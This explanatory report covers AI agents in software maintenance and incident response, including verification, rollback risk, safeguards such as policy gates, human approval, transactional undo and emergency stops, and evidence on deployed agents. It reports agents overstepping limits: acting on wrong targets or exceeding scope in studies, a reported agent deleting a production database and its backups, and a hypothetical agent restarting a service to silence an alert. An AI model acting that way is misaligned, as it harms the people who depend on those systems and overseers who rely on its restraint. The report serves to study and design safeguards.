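A team can state a rule that must always hold, called an invariant, instead of listing examples. Anthropic tested how much invariants help a model find bugs by giving Claude Mythos 5 old versions of four open-source projects containing 21 known bugs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). In some trials the researchers supplied the invariant that the code broke, and in others the model had to infer it. The model used four methods, including fuzzing, which tries large numbers of generated inputs, and symbolic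 execution, which treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that cause a failure.

| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when given the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

The model may have remembered some of these bugs. When researchers asked about them without showing the code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024. But memory would have helped in both columns, so it doesn't easily explain why informal proofs went from 8 to 21. A stronger objection is that the researchers supplied the exact rule that the code broke. A team checking a new patch doesn't know which rule the patch might break, so it would have to write down all of its rules.

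A formal specification states such rules in mathematical language that a program can check. For the payment cache, let C be the set of entries in the cache and U the set of entries that unfinished payments are using. The team wants both of these to hold at all times:

|C| ≤ 10,000 and U ⊆ C

The second rule excludes the patch that removes an entry still in use. The two rules can also conflict, a problem that no test has found. If 10,001 unfinished payments each use a different entry, U has more members than C may hold, and no program can satisfy both rules. The team has to decide whether to make new payments wait or let the cache temporarily exceed its limit. An agent asked only to "limit the cache" would have made that choice itself, possibly without telling the team.

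Even a plain request can be difficult to turn into a rule. Built In's *How Neurosymbolic AI Keeps AI Coding Agents Honest* gives the example of "delete the record", which could mean erasing it permanently or only hiding it from users. A system can detect such ambiguity by having a language model formalise the same sentence several times. If the results differ, the system prompts the developer to choose the intended meaning.

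Once the rules exist, a proof can cover every input they allow, far more than any set of tests can. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports on a project by Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company. Claude wrote proofs that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries would not crash under stated conditions, and a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input. Claude also fixed bugs and wrote new proofs for the fixed code. A typical proof was about 600,000 lines long, so the approach depends on a program to check the proofs.

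These proofs cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions written into them, so a library proven not to crash may still return the wrong answer. The project modelled programs that run a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time) in a simplified Linux environment. A payment program that handles many customers at once falls outside that model.

AWS applies similar methods to its own code. In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust* (All Things Distributed, 2026), Cook, who works on automated reasoning at AWS, says the company spent ten years proving properties of critical components and can now run the same proof tools on changes made by agents. This is probably the most practical use of formal methods for maintenance, because the team writes the specification once and can check many patches against it. AWS's *An unexpected discovery* also claims that verified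 code is easier to update and operate, but this claim is based on the company's own experience.

On 30 November 2026, AWS announced Project C2, which uses agents and automated reasoning to look for bugs. According to MarketBeat, an agent writes a formal description of what the code should do and checks the code against it. When the agent suspects a bug, it writes a test that demonstrates the failure, then proposes a fix. The test is useful because the formal description could be wrong, and a maintainer can run the test without trusting the description.

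AWS says C2 found nearly 800 reproducible bugs in 22 open-source databases and storage systems, including some that could lose or corrupt data. (CIOL reports "more than 800".) CNA's *Amazon's AWS unveils new software bugfinder at annual conference* quotes the company's claim that C2 finds bugs that language models do not. The total doesn't confirm this, because it doesn't show what a language model alone would have found in the same code. AWS has written patches for the most important bugs and is working with the affected projects. Access to C2 is still limited, and independent results would help show how much the automated reasoning contributes.

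### More changes than people can review

Finding a bug and writing a patch are now often quicker than deciding whether to accept the patch. If five engineers share 40 reviews a day at 20 minutes each, each engineer spends 2 hours and 40 minutes a day reviewing. If agents increase the number of changes fourfold, reviewing them as carefully would take each engineer almost 11 hours a day.

According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, organisations are aiming for roughly this fourfold increase, and people who review every line at that volume tire and start approving changes automatically. They recommend that people review designs, intentions and policies before an agent writes the code, and that machines do more of the checking afterwards. That could work for the cache if the design includes the rule about unfinished payments. If nobody thought of the rule, reviewers could miss the mistake because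 they would no longer read the lines where it might have been visible.

Open-source projects receive some of this work from outside. *Issues found*, the security firm Trail of Bits' running count from its AI-assisted bug hunt, listed 2,036 potential bugs by late August 2026. Of these, 466 (23%) had a merged fix and 213 had a fix that was still open. The other 1,357 had been reported or confirmed but had no merged or open fix. The total includes reports that the projects closed after review, so some may not have needed a fix, but somebody still had to read them. Anthropic's bug tests also produced results that needed sorting. They turned up 316 other bugs, of which 189 were already fixed or known. AWS acknowledges on the AWS Open Source Blog that AI-generated bug reports can create problems for these projects, but argues that the reports are also invaluable for security.

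The number of merged fixes doesn't measure the quality of the code a year later. Meta's acceptance rate and the Trail of Bits count cover patches only up to the merge, so they don't measure how many were later reverted, how many caused new faults, or how much harder the code became to change. AWS said at its conference that, after an initial slowdown, some of its teams were releasing changes to customers a median of four times as often. The speaker gave few details, according to MarketBeat, and a higher release rate would include any corrections to earlier mistakes. To learn whether agents reduce its maintenance work, a team should record reverts and repeat repairs for both agent-written and human-written changes over at least several months.

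### Rolling back past other changes

Faster development also makes rollback, the simplest repair, less safe. In the payment incident, rolling back from 2.8.0 to 2.7.4 removes the faulty cache, but if forty other changes went out in the same release, it removes those too. If one of them fixed a security hole in the handling of card numbers, the rollback would reopen it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem.

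The risk of a rollback grows with the number of changes it removes, just as the risk of error grows over many tool calls. If each change has a 2% chance of being unsafe to remove, the chance of removing at least one unsafe change is about 10% for a rollback past five changes and about 55% for one past forty. An agent that could safely roll back almost any release last year may therefore now need to inspect the intervening changes first, and customers have to wait while it does.

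Reverting only the cache change would avoid the problem, provided that no later change depends on it. Google's engineers also propose "fix-forward", in which an agent quickly writes and deploys a targeted patch and leaves everything else in place. They say reliability teams need to adopt this approach but report no success rate. ORCA produced a confirmed repair in about one in five cases, which suggests that a team should not rely on fix-forward alone. Fix-forward also loses part of the main advantage of code repair, because an urgent patch leaves less time for testing and review.

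A feature flag, a setting that turns part of a program on or off while it runs, is often safer. If the developers had put the new cache behind a flag, an agent could switch it off within seconds and keep the other forty changes. But the developers have to add the flag before the release and keep testing the program with the cache off, or the older code may stop working before anyone needs it.

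## Limiting and undoing what an agent does

An agent that changes a running service will sometimes change the wrong thing. Several safeguards limit the damage, roughly in this order: the agent's permissions, a list of allowed actions, a dry run, a risk check, human approval, a limited initial scope, a check of the outcome, and a rollback if that check fails. An emergency stop has to work at any point.

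### How agents behave without safeguards

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents with every confirmation prompt switched off. They built 69 routine tasks, such as rolling back a release or silencing an alert, and based each on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. They wrote 32 versions of each task's instruction, 2,208 in all, keeping the system and the correct action the same. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and how far a mistake would spread.

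For each task, the researchers listed the objects the agent should change and everything it had to leave alone. A program then compared the system before and after the run. An agent could cross a boundary by acting on the wrong target or by exceeding the scope, which means doing something broader or more destructive than the task required. For example, if an engineer asks for a rollback of the payment program, an agent that rolls back checkout instead has acted on the wrong target, while one that rolls back the payment program but also restarts every other service has exceeded the scope.

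In runs where the agent changed something, it crossed at least one boundary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the model and harness. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%, because in many runs the agent changed nothing. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives the higher range as a share of all runs.

Vague targets caused most errors. When the instruction named a unique target, the agents made only the intended change in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", that fell to 8.6%, because the agents tended to pick a plausible candidate and act on it. They were almost as likely to act when a mistake would reach shared or production systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

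Agents exceeded the scope most often when working on running systems. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% for other groups of tasks, such as managing code or build files. Routing rules and quotas are shared, so editing them for one service can affect others.

These figures show how much the safeguards may have to prevent, but they don't predict how often a deployed agent will cause an incident, because many of the instructions were deliberately vague and the three models are not among the strongest now on sale. The harness also affected the results. Codex-5.1-mini asked a clarifying question in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness and 10.5% in OpenCode.

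### Permissions and a list of allowed actions

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and that many jobs call for less, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). Maintenance agents usually need less. For example, an agent that handles slow payments only needs to read telemetry and roll back the payment program.

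Agents still need such limits when they have better tools. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a pilot study of agents that configure networks, found that agents succeeded more often with better-designed tools but caused collateral damage at the same rate. Whichever tools the agents used, the damage stayed small because the network kept each customer's routes separate. The pilot had at most 20 runs per condition, so these results are only suggestive.

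A team can also restrict the agent to a fixed list of actions. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes a design in which a planning agent can choose from only seven kinds of recovery action, each with a defined target and parameters. A separate program checks the plan's scope and looks for conflicts. If it rejects the plan, it returns the reason, and the planner may try again, up to three attempts in total. Another agent reviews the plan once the program accepts it.

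This design doesn't require anyone to trust the model, because the model can write only seven kinds of action. But a person has to handle any incident that needs another kind, and the design can still allow a permitted action on the wrong service.

### AWS Greenlight

Some limits depend on circumstances. A shop might allow an agent to roll back its payment program, but never to a version that lacks a security fix. Writing this rule into the agent's instructions isn't enough, because the model may not follow it.

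AWS began moving such rules outside the agent with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which became generally available in March 2026. The service converts plain-language rules into Cedar, an open-source policy language, and a gateway checks each tool call against them (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

AWS Greenlight, available in preview since December 2026, goes further. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes how it works:

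1. Greenlight blocks every tool and network destination by default, and the team chooses which to allow.
2. A language model drafts rules from material that the team selects, such as procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls.
3. Automated reasoning looks for rules that conflict and for paths to resources that the agent should not reach.
4. The team sees which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked, then accepts or rejects it.
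5. Greenlight sends the accepted rules to a gateway or sandbox outside the harness, where the agent can't change them.

Suppose the latest security fix went out in version 2.7.3 of the payment program. The shop's rule then becomes

allow a rollback only if target version ≥ 2.7.3

The rule allows a rollback to 2.7.4 but blocks one to 2.7.2, however convincing the agent's reasons. Someone has to keep the minimum version up to date. If 2.7.5 fixes another security hole and nobody updates the rule, it will still allow a rollback to 2.7.4.

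If automated reasoning finds a sequence of calls that breaks a rule, it returns that sequence as a counterexample. If no such sequence exists, it returns a proof. Like the proofs about source code, this proof covers only what the customer has modelled. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* reports that Bice of AWS acknowledged this limit. The language model may also have mistranslated a rule. AWS says AgentCore's policy service catches some bad translations by flagging rules that are too permissive, too strict or impossible to satisfy.

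Garman argued for Greenlight with a calculation that ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* reports. If an agent errs in 0.1% of steps, he said, it has about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The exact figure is

0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37

This assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the task. Greenlight prevents only errors that break a rule. If half of the agent's errors are permitted but wrong actions, and the agent recovers from every blocked call, its chance of success rises to 0.9995<sup>1000</sup>, or about 61%. That is a large improvement but still poor for unattended work.

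Named users such as Delta Air Lines have so far announced plans for Greenlight but have not reported results. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that customers who get their infrastructure, agents and security controls from one provider still need a way to test whether those controls work.

### Google's actuation gate

A dry run of the payment rollback might list the fifty copies it would replace and the other changes it would remove. It wouldn't show whether the remaining copies can handle the traffic while the others restart, so a separate risk check has to account for the system's state at that moment.

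Google combines the two in a gate called Actus, through which its agents must send every change to production. As Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe it, a reasoning agent, such as Google's AI Operator, proposes an action, and Actus fills in the missing parameters to produce a concrete plan. Actus then performs a dry run, confirms that the action addresses an open incident, and checks whether other actions are under way.

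The risk assessment accounts for current deployments, other incidents, the time of day, and how much more failure the service's objectives allow. Moving traffic away from a group of machines may be safe on an ordinary night but dangerous when the region is at its busiest. If the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, Actus sends the request for autonomous action to an engineer for approval instead. An agent can therefore lose some of its authority during an incident without anyone changing its settings.

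Because Actus is separate from the reasoning agent, Google can replace the model without weakening the checks. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often Actus stops harmful actions, lets them through, or delays harmless ones.

Another approach is to predict a plan's effects before carrying it out. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Adaptive Cloud Healing*, trained a small neural network on past faults to estimate how each recovery step would change a system's health. Their system carries out a plan only if the predicted result exceeds a threshold. Its safety score was 0.89 with this check and 0.58 without it, and the average recovery time was about the same (72 and 77 seconds). The evidence is weak because it comes from one set of injected faults and a small language model from 2023. A network trained on past faults may also be wrong about new ones.

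### Human approval and its failure rate

Approval protects the system only if the reviewer rejects harmful requests. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic gave approval fatigue as a reason for adding a mode with fewer prompts.

A 93% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most requests may be harmless. The number of harmful actions that get through is

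N × h × (1 − d)

where N is the number of requests, h is the share that are harmful, and d is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer rejects. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 are harmful. A careful engineer rejects 18 of them, along with 52 harmless requests that she isn't sure about. She approves 93% of all requests, and two harmful actions get through. A colleague who approves 93% at random, without reading anything, lets about 19 through. Their approval rates are identical, so a team that wants to know d has to measure it, for example by mixing in harmful test requests that the gate will block whatever the reviewer decides.

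The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people struggle to supervise automation in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about industrial plants. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people with the cases its designers couldn't automate, but without the routine work people lose the skills those cases demand. People are also bad at watching for rare events over long periods. And if a computer makes a decision because it can do so faster or better than a person, that person is poorly placed to check the result. An engineer who has approved 200 correct rollbacks may have had little practice diagnosing faults when the 201st is wrong.

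Approval also takes time. If the engineer needs ten minutes to wake up and read the evidence, a six-minute repair takes sixteen.

The usual reply is that low-risk actions need no approval. Ji and colleagues consider full autonomy reasonable when a task changes one contained object, but want a person to approve changes to shared systems such as traffic routing. Bice similarly said that approving every step doesn't scale, and that people should supervise agents whose limits someone has verified beforehand. At five minutes each, 1,000 reviews take about 83 hours. Reviewing only the riskiest 100 takes just over eight hours and lets the engineer give each one more attention.

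This is a good answer if someone can reliably identify the low-risk actions. The agent itself may not judge this well, since the agents in the experiment acted about as often when a mistake would reach production as when it wouldn't. Low-risk actions should instead be identified by a fixed list or a separate gate, based on the target as well as the type of action. For example, a restart is low-risk when it affects one copy of the payment program, but not when it affects all fifty at noon.

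### Starting with one copy

After approval, the agent can first apply the change to a small part of the system, which also tests the diagnosis. If the payment service has fifty equally busy copies, rolling back one affects about 2% of payments, and that copy's memory use should show within ten minutes whether the release was at fault. If so, the agent can roll back the rest.

Meanwhile, customers served by the other 49 copies wait ten more minutes. A team might skip this step for a familiar rollback. Some changes also can't be tried on a small scale first, such as an edit to the only DNS entry for a region.

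Google similarly limits a new agent's authority at first by requiring approval for its actions. The agent gains autonomy for particular kinds of incident only after sustained success on cases whose answers human experts have verified.

### Undoing a change that made things worse

Stratus, one of the agents in SREGym, treats undoing as part of every repair. In *STRATUS*, a paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe its separate agents for detecting, diagnosing, mitigating and undoing. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. The mitigation agent groups its commands into transactions, each of which Stratus keeps or undoes as a whole.

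To decide which, it measures the severity of the system's state s:

μ(s) = w<sub>1</sub>|A| + w<sub>2</sub>|V| + w<sub>3</sub>|L|

Here |A| is the number of alerts, |V| the number of violated service-level agreements, and |L| the number of capacity losses, such as unhealthy machines. The weights w are positive. A total outage has infinite severity.

Stratus records the state s<sub>pre</sub> before a transaction, runs up to K commands, and observes the resulting state s<sub>post</sub>. It keeps the changes if

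μ(s<sub>post</sub>) ≤ μ(s<sub>pre</sub>) and s<sub>post</sub> is not a total outage

Otherwise it undoes them and returns to s<sub>pre</sub>. Chen and colleagues call the resulting property Transactional No-Regression. If s<sub>0</sub> is the state in which Stratus detected the fault, then

μ(s) ≤ μ(s<sub>0</sub>) for every state s outside a transaction

The proof is by induction. Reading changes nothing, a transaction that Stratus keeps can't raise the severity, and one that it undoes leaves the severity unchanged.

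In the payment incident, suppose the weights are 1 for an alert, 5 for a violated agreement and 3 for a capacity loss. The agent wrongly suspects that the network is losing payment calls, so it makes checkout retry more often. The extra retries make the incident worse, so Stratus undoes the change. The agent then rolls back the release.

| Moment | Alerts | Violated agreements | Capacity losses | Severity |
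|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus detects the fault | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Checkout retries more often | 3 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Stratus has undone the change | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| The rollback is half finished | 4 | 2 | 1 | 17 |
| The rollback is complete | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The severity of 17 doesn't violate the property, because it occurs inside a transaction. Chen and colleagues deliberately allow such peaks because many good repairs briefly make a system worse. In one of their examples, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11. But customers experience the peak too, so an agent can satisfy the property and still make the service temporarily worse for them.

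### Where the guarantee can fail

The proof assumes that only one writer changes the system at a time. Stratus uses a lock to enforce this among its own agents, but the lock doesn't stop an engineer or a Kubernetes controller from making changes. If an engineer corrects a setting during a transaction, the undo may overwrite her correction.

The proof also assumes that the system doesn't change while the agents read its state. In the payment incident, memory keeps growing during the diagnosis, so the severity may rise above its initial value before any agent acts. If a sale starts halfway through a correct rollback, the extra traffic may also raise the severity, and Stratus may undo the repair.

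Another assumption is that undo restores the earlier state exactly. Stratus keeps a stack of the previous states of the objects it changes, and restores them in reverse order. It rejects commands that have no undo, or substitutes a reversible version, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. This suits Kubernetes, which works from declared states. But restoring checkout's old retry setting doesn't take back the calls already sent, so the severity may stay above 7 until the queue drains. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that application data and contact with outside systems can make a perfect undo impractical.

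Stratus limits each transaction to 20 commands to reduce risk, but this doesn't limit the harm a transaction can do, because one command can delete a database.

The severity formula doesn't account for every kind of harm. For example, deleting the queue of unprocessed payments would lower the severity, so Stratus would keep that change unless another rule blocked the deletion.

### Actions that no rollback can reverse

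Some effects remain whatever the agent does next. The table gives common examples and ways to reduce the risk.

| Action | Why undoing it fails | Safer alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting payment records that have no backup | Nothing is left to restore | Hide the records and erase them after 30 days |
| Emailing customers about an outage | People may already have read the email | Hold the email until a person approves it |
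| Charging a card twice | A refund returns the money, but the customer may have gone overdrawn | Give each order an identifier that blocks a second charge |
| Writing a password to a shared log | Someone may have copied it | Remove secrets before writing, and replace any password that leaks |

Backups help only if the agent can't delete them too. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS in which an agent working on a task in a test environment reportedly deleted the production database and its volume-level backups. When there is no safer alternative to a destructive action, a person should approve it first, even if the agent has a long record of success.

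### What undo added in Stratus's tests

Chen and colleagues tested Stratus on the repair problems in two live benchmarks. Using GPT-4o, it solved 9 of 13 problems (69.2%) in AIOpsLab, while the next best agent solved 46.2%. In ITBench, it solved 9 of 18 (50.0%), while the benchmark's own agent solved 9.2%. However, Stratus solved eight of those nine just by restarting pods, which Chen and colleagues concede may not work on real faults.

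The AIOpsLab results are therefore more informative, and the researchers repeated them with parts of Stratus removed:

| Version of Stratus | Problems solved, of 13 |
|---|---|
| Retries, with undo after each failure | 9 |
| Retries, without undo | 3 |
| One attempt only | 2 |

Retrying helped very little unless Stratus first cleaned up after the failed attempt, which suggests that failed repairs often left the system harder to fix. The full version averaged 812 seconds per problem, compared with 223 for the next best agent. The test used only 13 problems and a model from 2024, so the size of the benefit for current agents is uncertain.

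These tests also took place on demonstration systems. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 operations systems built on language models and found only two that were allowed to change anything. Both worked within tight restrictions, and neither was supported by evidence from a controlled comparison in production.

### Emergency stop

Engineers need a way to halt agents when the other safeguards fail. Google's "Red Button" can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw permission for autonomous action across the company. Google also requires rate limits and automatic circuit breakers, which stop an agent that repeats itself. A limit of three restarts a day would quickly expose an agent that was restarting the payment program every 40 minutes to keep an alert from firing.

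Stopping an agent halfway through an action can itself cause harm. If an engineer pressed the stop button at the worst moment of the rollback in the worked example, the service could stay at a severity of 17, with some copies running each version. For each type of action, the team should decide in advance whether a stop freezes, finishes or undoes it.

The stop command must reach the agent even when the system is broken. An agent that misconfigures the network could cut off the command's route. Short-lived permissions reduce this risk. An agent that has to renew its access every few minutes through a gate that engineers control cannot keep starting new changes for long after it loses contact with the gate.

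## What deployed agents are allowed to do and what they achieve

Most agents in the research literature have too little authority to need an emergency stop. Zhao and colleagues classified the 22 operations systems in their audit by the most each one did during its evaluation without a new human decision, even if its design allowed more. The table gives their count of systems at each of the four authority levels.

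| Authority level | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 14 | COMET suggests which team should handle an incident and explains why |
| Read-only investigation | 6 | RCAgent chooses its own diagnostic queries in a workflow at Alibaba Cloud |
| Approved action | 0 | None |
| Bounded autonomous action | 2 | Nissist and Stratus |

The classification is strict. One of the 14 advisory systems writes scripts for administering servers, but its evaluation only tested the scripts and didn't use them to repair a production service. Another has a panel of agents vote on the cause of a fault. It counts as advisory because the agents receive all their evidence in advance and can't ask for more.

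Zhao and colleagues counted no systems that act with human approval, but they excluded systems known only from marketing claims, so the count is weak evidence of what companies do. Companies often describe such systems in their own accounts. LegalZoom's *Earning the Right to Act* describes an agent that reads a support ticket about a faulty customer record, traces the inconsistency, drafts a correction, and posts it in a chat thread with two buttons, Approve and Reject. Delta Air Lines also keeps its agents under human supervision, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*. Delta built a switch that cuts off an agent's traffic within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold.

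### Five grades of evidence

Zhao and colleagues also graded the strongest evidence for each system by how demanding the test was, so a very capable agent can still have a low grade.

| Grade | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design or proposal | Whether it works |
| E1 | A benchmark, including tests with injected faults | Whether it can handle faults that arise naturally |
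| E2 | Past production incidents, replayed | How it would do without hindsight |
| E3 | A user study, or use in production | Whether incidents end sooner or do less harm |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production that measures recovery and harmful effects | Whether other companies would get the same result |

A grade applies only to the tested part of a system. RCACopilot, a diagnosis system, has a program that collects diagnostic data in production and a language model that names the type of root cause. If researchers tested the model's diagnoses only on past incidents, the collector's use in production is not evidence that those diagnoses are right.

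Twelve of the 22 systems have some E3 evidence, but most of it concerns advice or investigation. One of them, FLASH, diagnoses recurring incidents. Its evaluation used 250 production incidents, but the diagnostic tools returned prepared outputs, so it didn't test how the agent handles slow or failed queries.

Nissist and Stratus are the two systems that can change a service, and Nissist has the better evidence. It finds a suitable procedure in a company's troubleshooting guides and past mitigations, carries out the steps that its software supports, and leaves the rest to the on-call engineer. The paper that introduced Nissist calls it a copilot, a term usually used for tools that only advise. Nissist's E3 grade comes from a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. The study didn't analyse rollback or compare production incidents with and without Nissist. Stratus has only E1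 evidence, from tests on demonstration systems.

Neither has an E4 grade, because the comparison needed for that grade would have to let the agent act on real customers' services and count the damage as well as the recoveries. A wrong action in a trial of autonomous repair could cause an outage, whereas a wrong diagnosis in a read-only trial wastes an engineer's time. Evidence therefore tends to be weakest for the systems with the most authority.

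### Narya, and the advantage of a narrow task

Zhao and colleagues found only one E4 result, and it came from Narya, which doesn't use a language model. Narya predicts failures that threaten virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical hardware) and chooses preventive actions from a small, fixed set. Its developers ran nine experiments in production and measured the outcomes over fifteen months.

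Narya could reach this grade because its task is narrow and repetitive. Each prediction leads to one of a few possible actions, and the system can automatically measure what happens to the machines afterwards. With enough cases, its developers can compare the actions directly. SCELM, which assesses software changes, ran for eleven months but has only an E3 grade because nobody directly measured its effect on operations.

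Narya would not help with the payment incident, because its actions protect machines from failing and the payment program's fault is in its code. But a shop could test a payment agent in a similar way by limiting it to one decision, such as whether to roll back a recent release. Zhao and colleagues expect agents to gain authority through many narrow permissions, each supported by its own evidence. They argue that a team should withdraw a permission if the evidence or the system changes.

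### Google's controlled test of AI advice

Google has tested a language model that advises on-call engineers. When someone declares an incident, the model reads monitoring anomalies, logs, procedures and similar past incidents, then gives the engineer one likely cause and some steps for checking it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that these hypotheses reduced mean time to mitigate (MTTM) by 10% in an A/B test against incidents handled without them.

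This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because a quiet month or a change in staff would affect both groups. The average should also include incidents in which a wrong hypothesis misled the engineer. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't give the number of incidents or a margin of error, and nobody outside Google has checked the result.

Few companies could repeat the test. A common rule of thumb gives the number of incidents needed in each group as

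n ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)<sup>2</sup>

where δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much incident times vary. This gives the test about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Incident times vary a lot, so suppose σ equals the average. Detecting a 10% reduction then takes about 1,600 incidents in each group. A shop with ten incidents a month would need almost 27 years.

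Google's other figure is larger but harder to interpret. Its investigation dashboards run more than a hundred automatic checks written by product teams and gather the relevant evidence on one page. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report a roughly 44% reduction in MTTM for "supported incidents", but they describe no comparison group. Supported incidents may also be more familiar than the rest, in which case engineers might have resolved them quickly without the dashboards. The 44% therefore can't be applied to all of Google's incidents or added to the 10%.

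### AI Operator and its missing outcome figure

Google's AI Operator is the first to respond to production alerts. It investigates several possible causes in parallel and chooses a mitigation. It handles minor incidents on its own, but a person must approve critical operations. If it can't find the cause, or the incident falls outside its limits, it calls an engineer and posts its investigation so far.

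Google tests the agent every night on recent incidents. A language model grades its reasoning and tool calls, while a stricter program grades the mitigation. It accepts an answer only if every detail matches the reference, so "roll back" gets no credit unless the agent also names the right program and version. In one failed case, the language model criticised the agent's logic and filed a bug report with a plan for improving it.

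The reference answers come partly from engineers. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system suggests a description of the mitigation, which she can accept, edit or reject. This collects data efficiently, but matching the engineer's action isn't the same as achieving a good outcome. If she gave the payment program more memory and the agent proposed rolling back the release, the agent could lose marks even if rolling back was the better repair. Tired engineers may also accept a slightly wrong description.

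Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that AI Operator has run successfully across thousands of incidents. They don't say how many it resolved alone, how often its actions failed or did harm, or how it affected mean time to mitigation (MTTM). Google's public evidence that AI shortens incidents therefore comes from tools that help engineers, and none of it measures the agent's autonomous repairs.

### Read-only triage at Amazon's Kiro

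The server team for Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, uses an agent to investigate every ticket in the team's queues. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when responses from one of the AI models that Kiro offers began to stall. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had narrowed the cause to either a production bug or capacity scaling, and it recommended a next step with links to its evidence. The on-call engineer then had to decide whether to escalate the problem or address the bug.

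Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. The agent's credentials matter more than this percentage, because they limit it to read-only access to the team's AWS accounts. It can still write to tickets, and a shared tracker stops agents that notice the same incident from filing duplicate escalations. The agent also drafts code fixes and new alarm thresholds, but a person must review them.

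The agent can do work that a tired engineer would probably skip. In an earlier incident, errors on a new model looked like a service-wide shortage of capacity. The agent matched each error to the routing record for its request and found that 96.5% of them came from two isolated groups of servers. From there it found uneven quotas, and then a bug in a system that Kiro depends on.

For ambiguous decisions, the team asks models from three companies the same question and collects more evidence if they disagree. Agreement is less informative because three models given the same misleading graph may make the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues list this as a failure that only independent evidence can reveal.

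### Two accounts from Anthropic

Anthropic uses its model Claude in a similar role for continuous integration, the system that tests each code change before engineers merge it. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports that Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and that in the fastest cases it identifies the root cause in this analysis within four minutes. One night, about 44 tests on a new service stopped running. Claude traced this to a feature flag that someone had turned on that morning and judged it safe to turn off. An engineer asked a colleague to do so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

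Most of the agent's repairs are pull requests that an engineer reviews, merges and deploys. A separate agent has more freedom. It releases new features gradually and automatically expands or reduces each rollout based on what it observes. The engineer who built it gave it his own permissions, a practice Google rules out for its agents. He reports no results for this agent. Failures in this testing system mainly delay Anthropic's own engineers, so the same freedom would be riskier in a service that takes customers' payments.

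Palcuie is more sceptical in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a conference talk that InfoQ published in August 2026. He works on keeping Claude available to customers, and he said that Claude does not fix Anthropic's incidents by itself. He considers it superhuman at gathering evidence but unreliable at interpreting it.

Palcuie's example of good work comes from New Year's Eve, when requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began to fail. Claude found an error in the code that processes images, then noticed that each failing request it inspected contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests. Claude checked when those accounts had been created and found about 4,000 accounts from the same period with the same email pattern, most of them still unused. It concluded that the cause was fraud. Palcuie said he would have reported the problem as an ordinary bug and looked no further.

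### A lost cache that looks like extra demand

Palcuie's example of bad work involves a cache. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. The servers store intermediate results for the earlier tokens so they don't have to repeat the calculations. If they lose this cache, they have to process many prompts again from the beginning, and the number of requests on Palcuie's graph roughly doubles just as errors appear.

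Claude repeatedly read this graph as a rise in demand and recommended more servers. The lost cache had caused the extra load, so the useful response was to find out why the cache had failed. Palcuie said he had corrected Claude six or seven times. A note in its instructions fixes this particular mistake, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause again in other situations. He also worries that a new engineer would believe Claude's explanation.

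Checkout's retries create the same pattern in the payment incident. In both cases, it would help to count customers' requests as they enter the system. If that number is flat while the load inside rises, the system is creating the extra work itself.

Palcuie was describing his experience with particular models, and newer ones may do better. The Kiro agent found uneven quotas, which shows that an agent can reject a capacity explanation when it checks the right records. But neither company reports how often its agent makes this mistake, so these examples show only that both outcomes happen.

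### Learning from earlier incidents

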